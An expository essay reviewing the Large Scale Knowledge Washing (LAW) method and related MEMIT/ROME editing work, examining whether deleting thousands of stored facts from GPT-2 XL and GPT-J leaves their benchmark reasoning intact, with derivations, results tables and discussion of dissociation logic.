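# Whether erasing thousands of facts from MLP weights leaves a language model's reasoning intact

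## How facts are stored in MLP weights, and what separability would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Training enables it to state facts that the prompt does not contain, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and to work through material that is new to it, such as an arithmetic word problem. Both abilities depend on the same set of numbers, the model's weights. Researchers do not yet know whether facts and reasoning are so mixed together in those weights that removing one harms the other. A developer who must remove private or copyrighted material from a finished model needs to know what else the model will lose.

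*Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAW (Large Scale Washing), a method that deletes tens of thousands of facts from two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, by altering weights in a few of their layers. The paper reported that reasoning mostly survived, meaning performance on tasks that need no prior knowledge of a subject, such as answering from a supplied passage or doing mathematics. Other researchers have found that editing many facts damages a model's performance on unrelated tests. These findings bear on the separability hypothesis, which holds that factual knowledge and reasoning use parts of a model that can be changed independently. Judging the hypothesis requires knowing what an edit does to the weights and what counts as a "part".

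### From prompt to predicted word

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are transformers, like nearly every current language model. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers) called its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "Needle" can reflect that "Space" came before it. The MLP layer processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to the hidden state. After the last block, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

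An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix maps the hidden state to a longer vector, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The non-linear function, in its simplest form, sets negative entries to zero. The second matrix, the output matrix W, maps the result back to the original length. The input to W is called the key, and its output is called the value.

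These names come from the idea that an MLP layer works as a memory. The inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) then examined what the memories contain in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 memory cells from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which has 4,096 cells in each MLP layer. For each sampled cell, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern in every cell. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, more of them concerned subject matter, such as television shows.

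A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single cell. So we cannot expect each fact to have its own cell that could be emptied to delete it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the whole output matrix W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s, instead of modeling it cell by cell. If a matrix multiplies a vector k and returns a vector v, we can regard it as storing the pair (k, v). A single matrix can store many pairs, all spread over the same entries. The key k is a whole pattern of activity across the layer's cells.

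A GPT model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". According to Meng and colleagues, attention in the early layers gathers the words of the name into the hidden state at the name's last token. In the middle layers, the first MLP matrix turns that hidden state into a key that represents the Space Needle. W maps the key to a value that carries properties of the Space Needle, including its city, and the layer adds this value to the hidden state. Several consecutive layers do this. In later layers, attention copies the accumulated information from the name to the last word of the prompt, where the model uses it to predict "Seattle".

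Their evidence for this route comes from a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, first normally and then with random noise on the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they ran it with the noise again but restored one hidden state at a time to its clean value. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The result is consistent with this route, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) mentions a later finding by Hase and colleagues that the places causal tracing identifies are not necessarily the best places to edit.

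### Writing to the memory

If W stores pairs, an editor can try to write a new pair into it. Meng and colleagues first did this for single facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts at once. LAW builds on MEMIT, so MEMIT's formula is worth deriving in full.

Suppose the layer holds n old pairs. Write their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Perfect storage would mean WK = V. When there are more pairs than the key has entries, this is in general impossible, so assume that training has found the best compromise, the W with the smallest total squared error:

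‖WK − V‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the condition that this W satisfies:

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Now an editor wants to add u new facts, with keys Kₑ and desired values Vₑ. The task is to find a change Δ such that W + Δ fits the old and the new pairs together as well as possible, which means minimising

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + ‖(W + Δ)Kₑ − Vₑ‖²

The same condition as before, applied to the enlarged set of pairs, reads

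(W + Δ)(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ) = VKᵀ + VₑKₑᵀ

Multiply out the left side and subtract the condition for the old W. Every term containing V drops out, which is fortunate, because nobody knows V:

Δ(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ) = (Vₑ − WKₑ)Kₑᵀ

Write R for the bracket on the right and multiply both sides by the inverse:

Δ = RKₑᵀ(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

For each new fact, the residual R holds the difference between the value the editor wants and the value W returns now. Kₑᵀ ties each residual to its key. KKᵀ records how strongly each pair of key entries occurs together in the old keys, and KₑKₑᵀ does the same for the new ones. For an input vector q, the change in the layer's output, Δq, is a weighted sum of the residuals, where each weight depends on how closely q resembles that fact's key. Because of the inverse, overlap between q and the key counts for little along directions that ordinary text uses heavily and for a lot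 along rarely used directions.

With a single new key k, the edit achieves a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended change, where s = kᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹k. This number is large when k points along directions that the old keys hardly occupy. The edit gets 80% of the way if s is 4, but only 20% if s is 0.25, because the objective also penalises error on the old pairs. ROME instead requires the new value exactly, and minimises the error on the old pairs subject to that requirement. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), this is the major difference between the two objectives, and MEMIT's softer version gives a closed-form solution for a whole batch.

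To get each new key, the editor runs text containing the subject's name through the model, with various random lead-ins, and records what enters W at the name's last token. The editor then uses gradient descent to search for each new value, the vector that makes the model most likely to produce the new object when inserted at that token.

The old keys are harder to obtain, since nobody can list what training stored. But the formula needs only KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimate from sample text. They run 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the model, average kkᵀ over the keys they observe, and multiply the average by λ, which they set to 15,000 for GPT-J. KKᵀ is a sum over the old keys and the sample gives only an average, so λ stands in for the number of old keys. A larger λ gives the old associations more weight relative to the new ones. When they raised λ, the model kept more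 of its unrelated facts and its fluency, but fewer edits succeeded and fewer carried over to rephrased questions. The best overall score came at around 10,000. The right setting seems to vary a good deal. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports 4,000 for a LLaMA model, and Wang and colleagues used between 20,000 and 100,000 when they ran MEMIT for comparison with LAW.

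The estimate also assumes that the stored keys look like a random sample of the keys that Wikipedia text produces. The formula mainly protects the directions that are common in those keys. If some kind of reasoning uses directions that are rare in them, KKᵀ gives those directions little weight, so the formula does little to keep an edit from disrupting that reasoning.

MEMIT spreads each change over several layers because smaller changes to each matrix should do less harm. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first calculates the total change required in the hidden state at layer 8, then edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of it. Since this edit affects every layer above, MEMIT recomputes the hidden states before editing layer 4 to produce a fifth of the remaining change. It continues this way up to layer 8, which is edited to produce the rest. Using more of these layers improved the results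 on every measure of editing. Edits to late MLP layers or to attention did considerably worse.

### Deleting a fact, and editing one fact after another

The edits described so far insert a fact, so they have a new value to aim for, which deletion lacks. One workaround is to insert an empty value. For the triple (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak), MEMIT can make the model follow "James Gobbo resides in" with the end-of-text token. Wang and colleagues object that this still adds an association to the model's finite memory and may disturb the associations already stored there.

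Deletion in the strict sense would mean refitting W to the old pairs without the unwanted ones. Wang and colleagues point out that this needs the old values, which nobody has. The algebra contains a second obstacle. If Kₓ and Vₓ are the pairs to remove, the steps of the MEMIT derivation give

Δ = −(Vₓ − WKₓ)Kₓᵀ(KKᵀ − KₓKₓᵀ)⁻¹

and under the approximation that Wang and colleagues themselves adopt, Vₓ = WKₓ, the first bracket is zero and W does not change at all. It is like fitting a line through a cloud of points and then dropping a point that lay exactly on the line. The line stays where it was, and still passes through the place where the point used to be. A deletion method therefore has to push the outputs for the unwanted keys away from where they were, and LAW does this by searching for the Δ that disturbs those outputs most while it keeps the disturbance on ordinary text under a limit.

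Researchers can change many facts in a single update (batch editing) or in a series of updates, each applied to the already edited model (sequential editing). Meng and colleagues made 10,000 changes to GPT-J from CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as that an athlete plays a different sport. After a single MEMIT batch, the model preferred the new, false answer to the true one in 98.9% of cases. It preferred the right answer for 73.7% of questions about similar, unedited subjects, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, ended near 50% on both measures, and its performance began to decline at 32 edits.

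That comparison changes both the method and the schedule, so a better one holds the method fixed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 facts from the same collection. The score on neighbouring facts fell continuously, and the model lost some of the earlier edits, though far fewer than under ROME. The formula may explain these losses. A batch update balances all the new keys in a single solution. In a sequence, each update uses a KKᵀ measured on the original model, which doesn't include the earlier edits, so nothing protects them from later ones. These two measures don't show how much either schedule affects scores on general benchmarks, which test abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

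### Four things that "separable" can mean

These experiments treat factual knowledge as subject-relation-object triples, which cover only a narrow kind of knowledge. Meng and colleagues note that their representation leaves out spatial and temporal reasoning, as well as mathematical, linguistic and procedural knowledge. Even "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. For facts of this kind, the separability hypothesis has at least four versions, and evidence for one may not support another.

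- On the component version, MLP layers hold the facts and attention does the reasoning. One could then damage MLP layers quite freely without any loss of reasoning. Wang and colleagues do not believe this. They found that changes to W affect scores on reasoning tasks, and they regard MLP layers as critical for both.
- On the layer version, facts sit in the MLPs of certain layers and reasoning relies on others. The cost of an edit should then depend heavily on which layers the editor picks. Causal tracing points to the middle layers for recall, but it does not test what else those layers do.
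- On the direction version, facts and reasoning share the same matrices, but their keys point in different directions, so that a suitable Δ changes the output for one and leaves the other alone. This is closest to what Wang and colleagues propose. They think it plausible that some keys and values serve reasoning, some serve knowledge, and some serve both.
- On the designed-in version, ordinary training mixes the two, and separation appears only in models whose builders gave facts a store of their own. No result from GPT-J could refute this, since GPT-J has no such store.

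In the direction version of separability, a Δ can change the output for a fact's key without affecting any reasoning key exactly when the fact's key is not a linear combination of the reasoning keys. A few facts can easily meet this condition, because a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, which leaves plenty of room for them to differ from everything else. Tens of thousands of facts outnumber the available directions, so their keys have to share directions with one another, and probably with keys used for other purposes. Perfect independence then becomes unlikely, and the remaining question is how much reasoning a model loses for a given amount of forgetting. The scale of LAW's deletions therefore makes them a more interesting test than removing a dozen facts would be.

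### What a deletion experiment can prove

Deleting facts and testing what is left has the same form as studying patients with brain damage, and neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what such studies show. Their basic concept is the dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. A dissociation is called double when different damage does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example from language, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

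Losing the facts while keeping the reasoning is a single dissociation. It could occur because separate parts of the network do the two jobs, but there are other possible explanations. Both abilities may depend on one common resource, such as the general soundness of the network, with recall needing more of it. To name the suburb where James Gobbo lived, a model must rank one answer above thousands of others, while on a multiple-choice test it only has to prefer one ending to a few alternatives. The same mild damage could then ruin recall and barely change the test score. Or the reasoning test may be too coarse to detect a loss that did occur. A useful control is damage of equal size that does not target the facts. If that also wiped out recall and spared reasoning, the original result would show only that recall is fragile.

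Knowledge washing has one advantage over clinical evidence. A stroke damages whatever tissue it reaches, whereas LAW searches for a change to W that affects the chosen keys and spares ordinary text. If LAW succeeds and the reasoning tests are sensitive enough, then some change to W removes these facts and keeps these abilities, which directly supports the direction version. This result would offer little support for the component version, because an edit optimised to avoid collateral damage cannot show that untargeted damage to the same layers would be harmless.

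A double dissociation rules out more. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that it rules out any single underlying quantity p with which recall and reasoning both rise and fall. If recall is much worse after damage A than after damage B, but reasoning is much better, then p would have to be both lower and higher after A, which is impossible. For language models, the missing half would be an edit that badly harms reasoning but leaves closed-book recall (answering from the weights alone) largely intact.

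The proof assumes that both scores rise with p, but some quantities could raise one and lower the other. For example, a stronger tendency to answer from memory would help on closed-book questions and could hurt on open-book ones, where the answer is in a supplied text that may contradict the memory. Kadlec and van Rooij, following Dunn and Kirsner, recommend a more demanding pattern that does imply at least two processes. In this pattern, called the reversed association, the two scores move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others.

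Two processes need not depend on two separate parts, however. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a simulated network for reading words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network used both feed-forward and recurrent connections for every word, but concrete words made better use of the recurrent connections because they had more features of meaning than abstract words. Damage to the recurrent connections therefore impaired the reading of concrete words more, and damage to the feed-forward connections impaired the reading of abstract words more, although neither set was a module for either kind of word. Chance can also produce the pattern. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve.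 Someone who damages a network many times and reports the extreme cases will find dissociations in both directions, so a convincing result has to recur across models and sets of facts.

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely, which seems very close to the case of recall and reasoning in a transformer. Recall and reasoning both require the model to parse the prompt, keep track of what it asks and produce a fluent answer. If they differ only in a small final step, damage to that step could still separate them. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that even when a system is modular, double dissociations typically will not reveal its modules.

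These objections apply more strongly to some versions of the separability hypothesis than to others. Plaut's network had no module for abstract words, yet some damage impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and other damage did the reverse. The direction version requires little more than a cleaner form of this dissociation. The component and layer versions also assign a function to each part of the network, so a double dissociation would support them only if combined with evidence of what those parts do in the undamaged model.

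## The knowledge-washing experiments

Wang and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean solving tasks that need no prior knowledge of a domain. Their example is a puzzle that states a > b and b > c and asks how a compares with c. A model can solve this without knowing anything about the world, but to complete "James Gobbo resides in" it must have stored the answer. They hypothesise that reasoning and factual recall are "disentanglable", so a search over weight matrices can find one that lacks the facts but still supports reasoning.

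LAW's inventors believe that attention layers play a smaller role than MLP layers in encoding both facts and reasoning. LAW therefore has to remove facts from the same MLP matrices that they believe the model uses to reason.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues asked how to wash a model "without affecting" its reasoning. In the version they published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, they changed this to "minimizing the effects", which fits their results better.

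### How LAW searches for a deletion

Since LAW cannot refit the output matrix W without the unknown old values, Wang and colleagues begin with an objective that rewards fitting all the old pairs and penalises fitting the unwanted ones. With Kₓ and Vₓ again standing for the keys and values to remove, they look for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² − γ‖(W + Δ)Kₓ − Vₓ‖²

where γ sets how much the forgetting counts. Both terms simplify. W already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can, so adding Δ raises the first error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². In the second term, the approximation Vₓ = WKₓ leaves ‖ΔKₓ‖². The unknown values have now dropped out, and the objective is to minimise

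‖ΔK‖² − γ‖ΔKₓ‖²

Here ‖ΔK‖² is the disturbance to ordinary text and ‖ΔKₓ‖² is the disturbance to the unwanted facts. Wang and colleagues remark that the balance between the two might be hard to strike. The difficulty is in fact worse than that, because doubling Δ quadruples both terms. If γ is small, the best Δ is zero and nothing changes. If γ is large enough for some Δ to make the expression negative, then a larger multiple of that Δ always does better, and the search never ends. They therefore turn the first term into a limit:

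maximise ‖ΔKₓ‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖²/‖K‖² ≤ β

β limits how much the edit may disturb ordinary text. It measures the change in the matrix's output relative to the size of its input, so β = 0.1 does not mean that a tenth of the output changes. Calculating this limit requires only an estimate of KKᵀ, which comes from sample text, as in MEMIT.

MEMIT takes its keys from the subject's name, but LAW takes them from the end of the prompt. For the statement "ChatGPT is developed by OpenAI", Wang and colleagues run "ChatGPT is developed by" through the model and record the key at "by", the last token before the answer. This key can reflect the wording of the whole prompt because attention can carry information from the earlier words to that token.

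LAW's results depend heavily on where its search starts. When it started from a small random matrix with a budget of β = 0.2, GPT-2 XL could still answer 88% of the zsRE facts and 92% of the CounterFact facts that LAW was supposed to remove. Wang and colleagues therefore start from the finished MEMIT edit that makes the model follow each prompt with the end-of-text token. With the same budget, this left 0.1% of the zsRE facts and 13% of the CounterFact facts.

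They suggest that random starts get stuck in local optima. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the problem has the same structure as finding the first principal component of a data set, where every local maximum is also the global one. A true maximum would not be very useful either, because the objective rewards the total disturbance across all the facts, not the number of facts forgotten. It would generally put the entire allowed weight change into the single direction among the keys in which the unwanted facts stand out most from ordinary text, and would barely touch facts whose keys point elsewhere. LAW probably works well because its search stays close to the MEMIT edit, which handles each fact separately. If so, LAW is better described as a strengthened MEMIT edit than as an alternative to one, even though its inventors criticise MEMIT for adding associations to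 a finite memory.

The usual setting of β fits this reading. Wang and colleagues measure how much the MEMIT edit disturbs ordinary keys in a given layer, call that ratio β₀, and set β to 1.1β₀. Since β limits a squared length, the disturbance can exceed MEMIT's by only about 5%.

LAW edits several layers one at a time, from lowest to highest. Before each edit, it tests the model on the list of facts and drops those the model can no longer answer, so that each edit targets only the facts that remain. On GPT-2 XL with the Wikipedia facts, this re-check reduced the share of facts remaining from 24.0% to 19.3%, but it also lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 1.1 percentage points.

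### Models, facts and measurements

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion. Wang and colleagues also tried to adapt MEMIT to the newer 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but no more than 75% of the edits succeeded, compared with at least 96% on the two GPT models. They suspected that the cause was the choice of layers, the weight on the old associations or the sample text, and left Llama for future work. All the results below therefore come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models of one family.

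The facts come from three collections:

- zsRE is a question-answering data set with 19,086 facts. GPT-2 XL knew 1,212 of them and GPT-J knew 1,951.
- CounterFact supplies 20,877 facts after the removal of conflicting ones. These experiments wash its true answers and do not insert the false ones. GPT-2 XL knew 3,680 and GPT-J knew 5,702.
- Wiki-Latest is new. Wang and colleagues extracted triples from a copy of Wikipedia, had the model gpt-3.5-turbo turn a million of them into sentences, and kept 332,036 valid facts. GPT-2 XL knew 26,896 and GPT-J knew 40,182.

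LAW removes only the facts that a model "knows", meaning that the model produces the right answer within the ten tokens after the prompt. The headline figure of 332,036 counts every fact in the Wikipedia set, of which GPT-2 XL knows 8% and GPT-J knows 12%. LAW therefore targets tens of thousands of facts in each model, which is still far more than most editing experiments do.

The same ten-token test measures forgetting after the deletion. Every model starts with a score of 100%, and a perfect deletion would reduce it to zero. Wang and colleagues also report an F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared between the model's output and the right answer.

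The experiments use three benchmarks to measure reasoning. LAMBADA requires a model to predict the last word of a narrative passage, HellaSwag to choose the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene, and ARC Easy to answer grade-school science questions. ARC Easy hardly fits a definition of reasoning that excludes domain knowledge. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J solve so few of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K that their scores on it need separate treatment.

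Besides MEMIT, the comparison includes five methods that retrain the model by gradient descent. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to put the end-of-text token where the answer should be. A variant called ME-FT trains only on that position and mixes in unrelated sentences. FT-UL reverses the usual training objective to make the factual sentences less likely, while SeUL does this only for the words of the answer. The Who's Harry Potter method first trains a copy of the model more heavily on the facts, then trains the original to diverge from the copy.

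### What disappeared, and what it cost

The table gives the results for the Wikipedia facts, with the average of the three benchmarks as the measure of reasoning.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: facts still answered | GPT-2 XL: benchmark average | GPT-J: facts still answered | GPT-J: benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 51.05% | 100% | 65.60% |
| MEMIT | 29.7% | 50.29% | 25.4% | 64.36% |
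| LAW | 19.3% | 48.32% | 13.9% | 63.23% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.5% | 33.05% | 1.6% | 48.67% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 46.7% | 29.10% | 0.1% | 17.28% |
| ME-FT | 0.0% | 19.78% | 0.0% | 17.16% |
| SeUL | 0.0% | 16.47% | 0.0% | 16.95% |
| FT-UL | 0.0% | 16.81% | 0.0% | 16.69% |

LAW made GPT-2 XL lose about 21,700 facts and GPT-J about 34,600. The benchmark average fell by 2.7 points for GPT-2 XL and 2.4 for GPT-J. These losses are somewhat larger than they look, because a ruined model would still average about 17% by guessing on the two multiple-choice tests. GPT-2 XL lost about 8% of its score above that floor, and GPT-J lost about 5%.

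MEMIT removed fewer facts than LAW and did less damage. On GPT-2 XL, LAW did 10 points better on forgetting but lost 2 more points on the benchmarks. It is therefore hard to tell whether LAW separates facts from reasoning better than MEMIT does or just makes the same kind of edit more strongly. A fair comparison would adjust MEMIT until it removed as many facts as LAW, then compare their benchmark scores.

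The damage does not grow in proportion to the number of facts. On GPT-2 XL, LAW left 0.5% of the 1,212 known zsRE facts, and the benchmark average did not change. With 3,680 CounterFact facts, the average fell by 2.2 points, almost as much as it did after washing seven times as many Wikipedia facts. Part of the reason may be that LAW started from a MEMIT edit, and the edit for the Wikipedia set was more cautious, giving the old associations five times as much weight as the one for CounterFact. LAW also left 19% of the Wikipedia facts in place, compared with 11% of the CounterFact facts.

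Wang and colleagues also measured how well the washed models predict ordinary text, using 1,000 samples from educational web pages. They used log perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. Washing the Wikipedia facts with LAW raised it from 2.66 to 2.75 for GPT-2 XL and from 2.31 to 2.42 for GPT-J. They describe the effect of both LAW and MEMIT as slight, and it is small compared with that of SeUL, which reached 97 and 122. But the unedited GPT-J, with four times as many parameters, scores only 0.35 lower than the unedited GPT-2 XL, and LAW's increase for GPT-J is almost a third of that difference.

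The washed model answers questions about erased facts wrongly instead of saying that it does not know. Asked about the chess player Magnus Carlsen's citizenship, a model washed with LAW answered "Denmark" instead of "Norway". It answered "None" to a question about a comic-book universe, and "iban chat" when asked for the languages of a man named Yago Fernando da Silva. The answer "Denmark" is wrong, but the model evidently retained the information that the answer should be a country. Wang and colleagues think that later instruction tuning could teach such a model to say that it does not know.

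### Figures that disagree

Several numbers in the paper conflict, which affects how good LAW looks. For GPT-J on the Wikipedia facts, the main results give LAW a benchmark average of 63.87%, but the scores in the appendix (65.67% on LAMBADA, 64.52% on HellaSwag and 59.51% on ARC Easy) average 63.23%. The higher figure is identical to the average for GPT-J on CounterFact, so it looks like a copying error. If so, the benchmark average dropped by 2.4 points, not 1.7.

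The main results and the appendix also differ on how much knowledge remains after LAW. In the main results, GPT-J keeps 0.0% of the zsRE facts and 3.1% of the CounterFact facts, while in the appendix it keeps 4.5% and 8.6%. The earlier version by Wang and colleagues has the larger numbers in its main results too. A later, cleaner run could explain the smaller figures, but the benchmark averages printed beside them still match the appendix. The published main table may therefore combine the forgetting from one run with the reasoning from another. Until someone resolves this, 4.5% and 8.6% are the safer figures for GPT-J, since they at least appear in the same rows as the benchmark scores.

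The main table's caption names only LAMBADA for the reasoning column, but the numbers match the average of the three tests. The conference poster by Wang and colleagues also describes them as averages over several data sets.

The F1 scores are less reliable than the accuracies. For the unedited GPT-J on CounterFact, the paper gives an F1 of 0.4043 in one place and 0.2553 in another. The two measures can also rank the methods differently. On GPT-J with the Wikipedia facts, LAW leaves fewer correct answers than MEMIT but has the higher F1, 0.0846 against 0.0753.

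None of these discrepancies overturns the main finding. One of them helps estimate random variation, since the forgetting and reasoning results have no error bars. The appendix lists LAW on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact twice with what seem to be identical settings, once with 10.9% of facts remaining and 47.4% on LAMBADA, and once with 11.6% and 47.1%. If these are two runs, random variation is well under a point, and LAW's losses of 2 to 3 points are probably real. MEMIT's benchmark average on zsRE is only a quarter of a point above the unedited model's, which could be random variation.

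### Is recall simply more fragile?

The search from a random start accidentally serves as a rough untargeted control for the fragility of recall. It had the same budget of β = 0.2 as the search from the MEMIT edit, and it left about nine-tenths of the facts in place with a benchmark average of about 50.6%. So not every change within this budget wipes out recall. The control is imperfect because this search also targeted the unwanted facts and may not have used its whole budget.

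The retraining methods provide better evidence. After washing with Who's Harry Potter, GPT-2 XL still recalled 47% of the Wikipedia facts but scored only 29% on the reasoning benchmarks. After washing with LAW, it recalled only 19% of the facts but scored 48% on the benchmarks.

This is a double dissociation only in the weak sense that two kinds of damage cross, but it shows that the difference can't lie only in the network's general soundness. The pattern also appears with the CounterFact facts on GPT-2 XL, though the benchmark gap there is only 1.3 points. It does not appear on GPT-J. Who's Harry Potter completely wrecked that model on the Wikipedia set, and on the two smaller sets it left more facts intact and a higher benchmark average than LAW did. Because the pattern appeared in only one of the two models, it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

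### Reworded questions and unrelated facts

Wang and colleagues also tested LAW and MEMIT with paraphrases of the prompts used in the washing, because a model that failed only on the exact prompts would still have the fact. Even the unedited models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original prompts, so the washed models' paraphrase scores should be compared with those of the unedited models.

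On zsRE, the deletion carried over almost fully to paraphrased questions. GPT-2 XL answered 67.9% of them before washing and 1.4% after LAW, and GPT-J went from 69.7% to 0.4%. The deletion carried over less well on CounterFact, where GPT-2 XL fell from 46.3% to 12.7% and GPT-J from 50.6% to 14.9%. Both models kept more than a quarter of their original paraphrase score there, although only about a tenth of the facts remained when the questions used the original wording. Some of the facts counted as deleted after LAW are apparently still in the weights and come out when the question is reworded. MEMIT left more, with GPT-J still at 26.2% on the CounterFact paraphrases.

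The opposite risk is that washing removes facts it was not meant to target. To test this, Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 other facts from Wikipedia and measured GPT-2 XL's F1 score on them, which was 0.085 before washing. The score was still 0.085 when LAW washed zsRE, but it fell to 0.076 when LAW washed CounterFact and to 0.074 when it washed the Wikipedia set, a relative drop of 13%. The figures for MEMIT were similar.

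They also used neighbourhood prompts, which resemble the washed facts in form but concern different knowledge. On the CounterFact neighbourhood prompts, GPT-2 XL's F1 score rose from 0.063 to 0.073 after LAW, while GPT-J's fell from 0.067 to 0.058. The test shows that LAW did not erase everything of the same type, but scores this close to zero could easily hide a moderate loss of unlisted facts. This uncertainty also matters for the separability hypothesis, because an edit that weakened recall in general would be evidence about a shared retrieval process and weaker evidence that individual facts have their own directions.

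### Raising the dose

The most informative experiment varies β to find the point at which an edit's side effects set in. Wang and colleagues tested seven settings on GPT-2 XL. Three are fixed budgets, the same for every layer, and four are multiples of β₀, the disturbance that the MEMIT edit had already caused in each layer.

| Budget | CounterFact: facts still answered | CounterFact: benchmark average | zsRE: facts still answered | zsRE: benchmark average |
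|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 51.05% | 100% | 51.05% |
| β = 0.1 | 43.2% | 50.62% | 2.0% | 51.00% |
| β = 0.2 | 12.6% | 48.27% | 0.1% | 47.84% |
| β = 0.5 | 2.4% | 38.51% | 0.0% | 37.53% |
| β = 1.05β₀ | 12.7% | 49.10% | 0.7% | 51.12% |
| β = 1.1β₀ | 10.9% | 48.81% | 0.5% | 51.05% |
| β = 1.2β₀ | 9.7% | 47.74% | 0.1% | 50.88% |
| β = 1.5β₀ | 6.6% | 46.02% | 0.0% | 50.10% |

With the fixed budgets on CounterFact, the first 57 points of forgetting lower benchmark scores by 0.4 points, the next 31 by 2.4, and the last 10 by 9.8. Per fact removed, the loss at each step is roughly ten times as large as at the one before.

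At β = 0.5, GPT-2 XL's score falls by 38% on LAMBADA, 34% on HellaSwag and 36% on ARC Easy, once we allow for guessing on the multiple-choice tests. The drops are about equal, which looks more like a general decline of the model than the loss of a particular skill.

On zsRE, washing at β = 0.2 left only about one of the 1,212 facts. Raising β to 0.5 could therefore delete almost nothing more, yet the benchmark average dropped by another 10 points. The missing facts cannot explain this further drop, which must come from the larger Δ's effect on other inputs. So a benchmark loss after washing does not by itself show that the model needed the deleted facts to reason.

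How the budget is divided among the layers also matters. A uniform β of 0.2 and the layer-specific budget of 1.2β₀ left the same 0.1% of zsRE facts, but the layer-specific budget kept the benchmark average 3 points higher. On CounterFact, 1.05β₀ matched the forgetting of β = 0.2 and kept the average 0.8 points higher. Some of the collateral damage at a given level of forgetting is therefore avoidable. The curve for LAW is only an upper bound on the damage deletion must cause, and a better search might lower it further.

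Whether reasoning survives "intact" depends on how far along the dose-response curve the erasure goes. After the removal of the roughly 1,200 zsRE facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, its reasoning can fairly be called intact, as far as these benchmarks can measure. On CounterFact, none of the seven settings removed nearly all the facts while leaving the average benchmark score unchanged. These results roughly fit the direction version of the separability hypothesis, if many facts have directions largely to themselves and a harder-to-remove minority share theirs with other functions. They also fit the possibility that recall and reasoning depend on the same weights and recall is merely more sensitive to changes in them. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A developer with a legal duty to remove every fact on a list would have to work at the end of the curve where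 benchmark losses are greatest. On CounterFact, reducing GPT-2 XL's recall to 2.4% of the facts with a uniform budget removed more than a third of its benchmark score above the level of guessing.

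## Whether the washing scores measure reasoning, and what harder tests find

Wang and colleagues treat a reasoning task as one that needs no prior knowledge of its subject. LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC Easy fit this definition to very different degrees. None of them is a mathematics test, and only LAMBADA gives the model the text it needs to work out the answer.

### One item from each test

The items below are invented, but they follow the format of each test.

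A LAMBADA passage might read: "Marta hid the spare key in the teapot before her guests arrived. Hours later, when she found the study locked, she went back to the kitchen and reached into the". The right word is "teapot", but the last sentence alone would also allow "drawer" or "cupboard", so the model has to use the first sentence. LAMBADA comes closest to the definition of reasoning, but the model only has to find a word already in the passage, whereas in the puzzle that states a > b and b > c, it has to derive a relation that the text doesn't state.

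A HellaSwag item might begin "A man turns his bicycle upside down and takes off the flat tyre. He". One ending is "pulls out the inner tube and feels along it for the hole", and another is "pours the tyre into a glass". Choosing the right one requires knowing roughly how people mend punctures. This is stored knowledge about the world, but nobody would write it as a triple with a named subject, so a washing list is unlikely to contain it.

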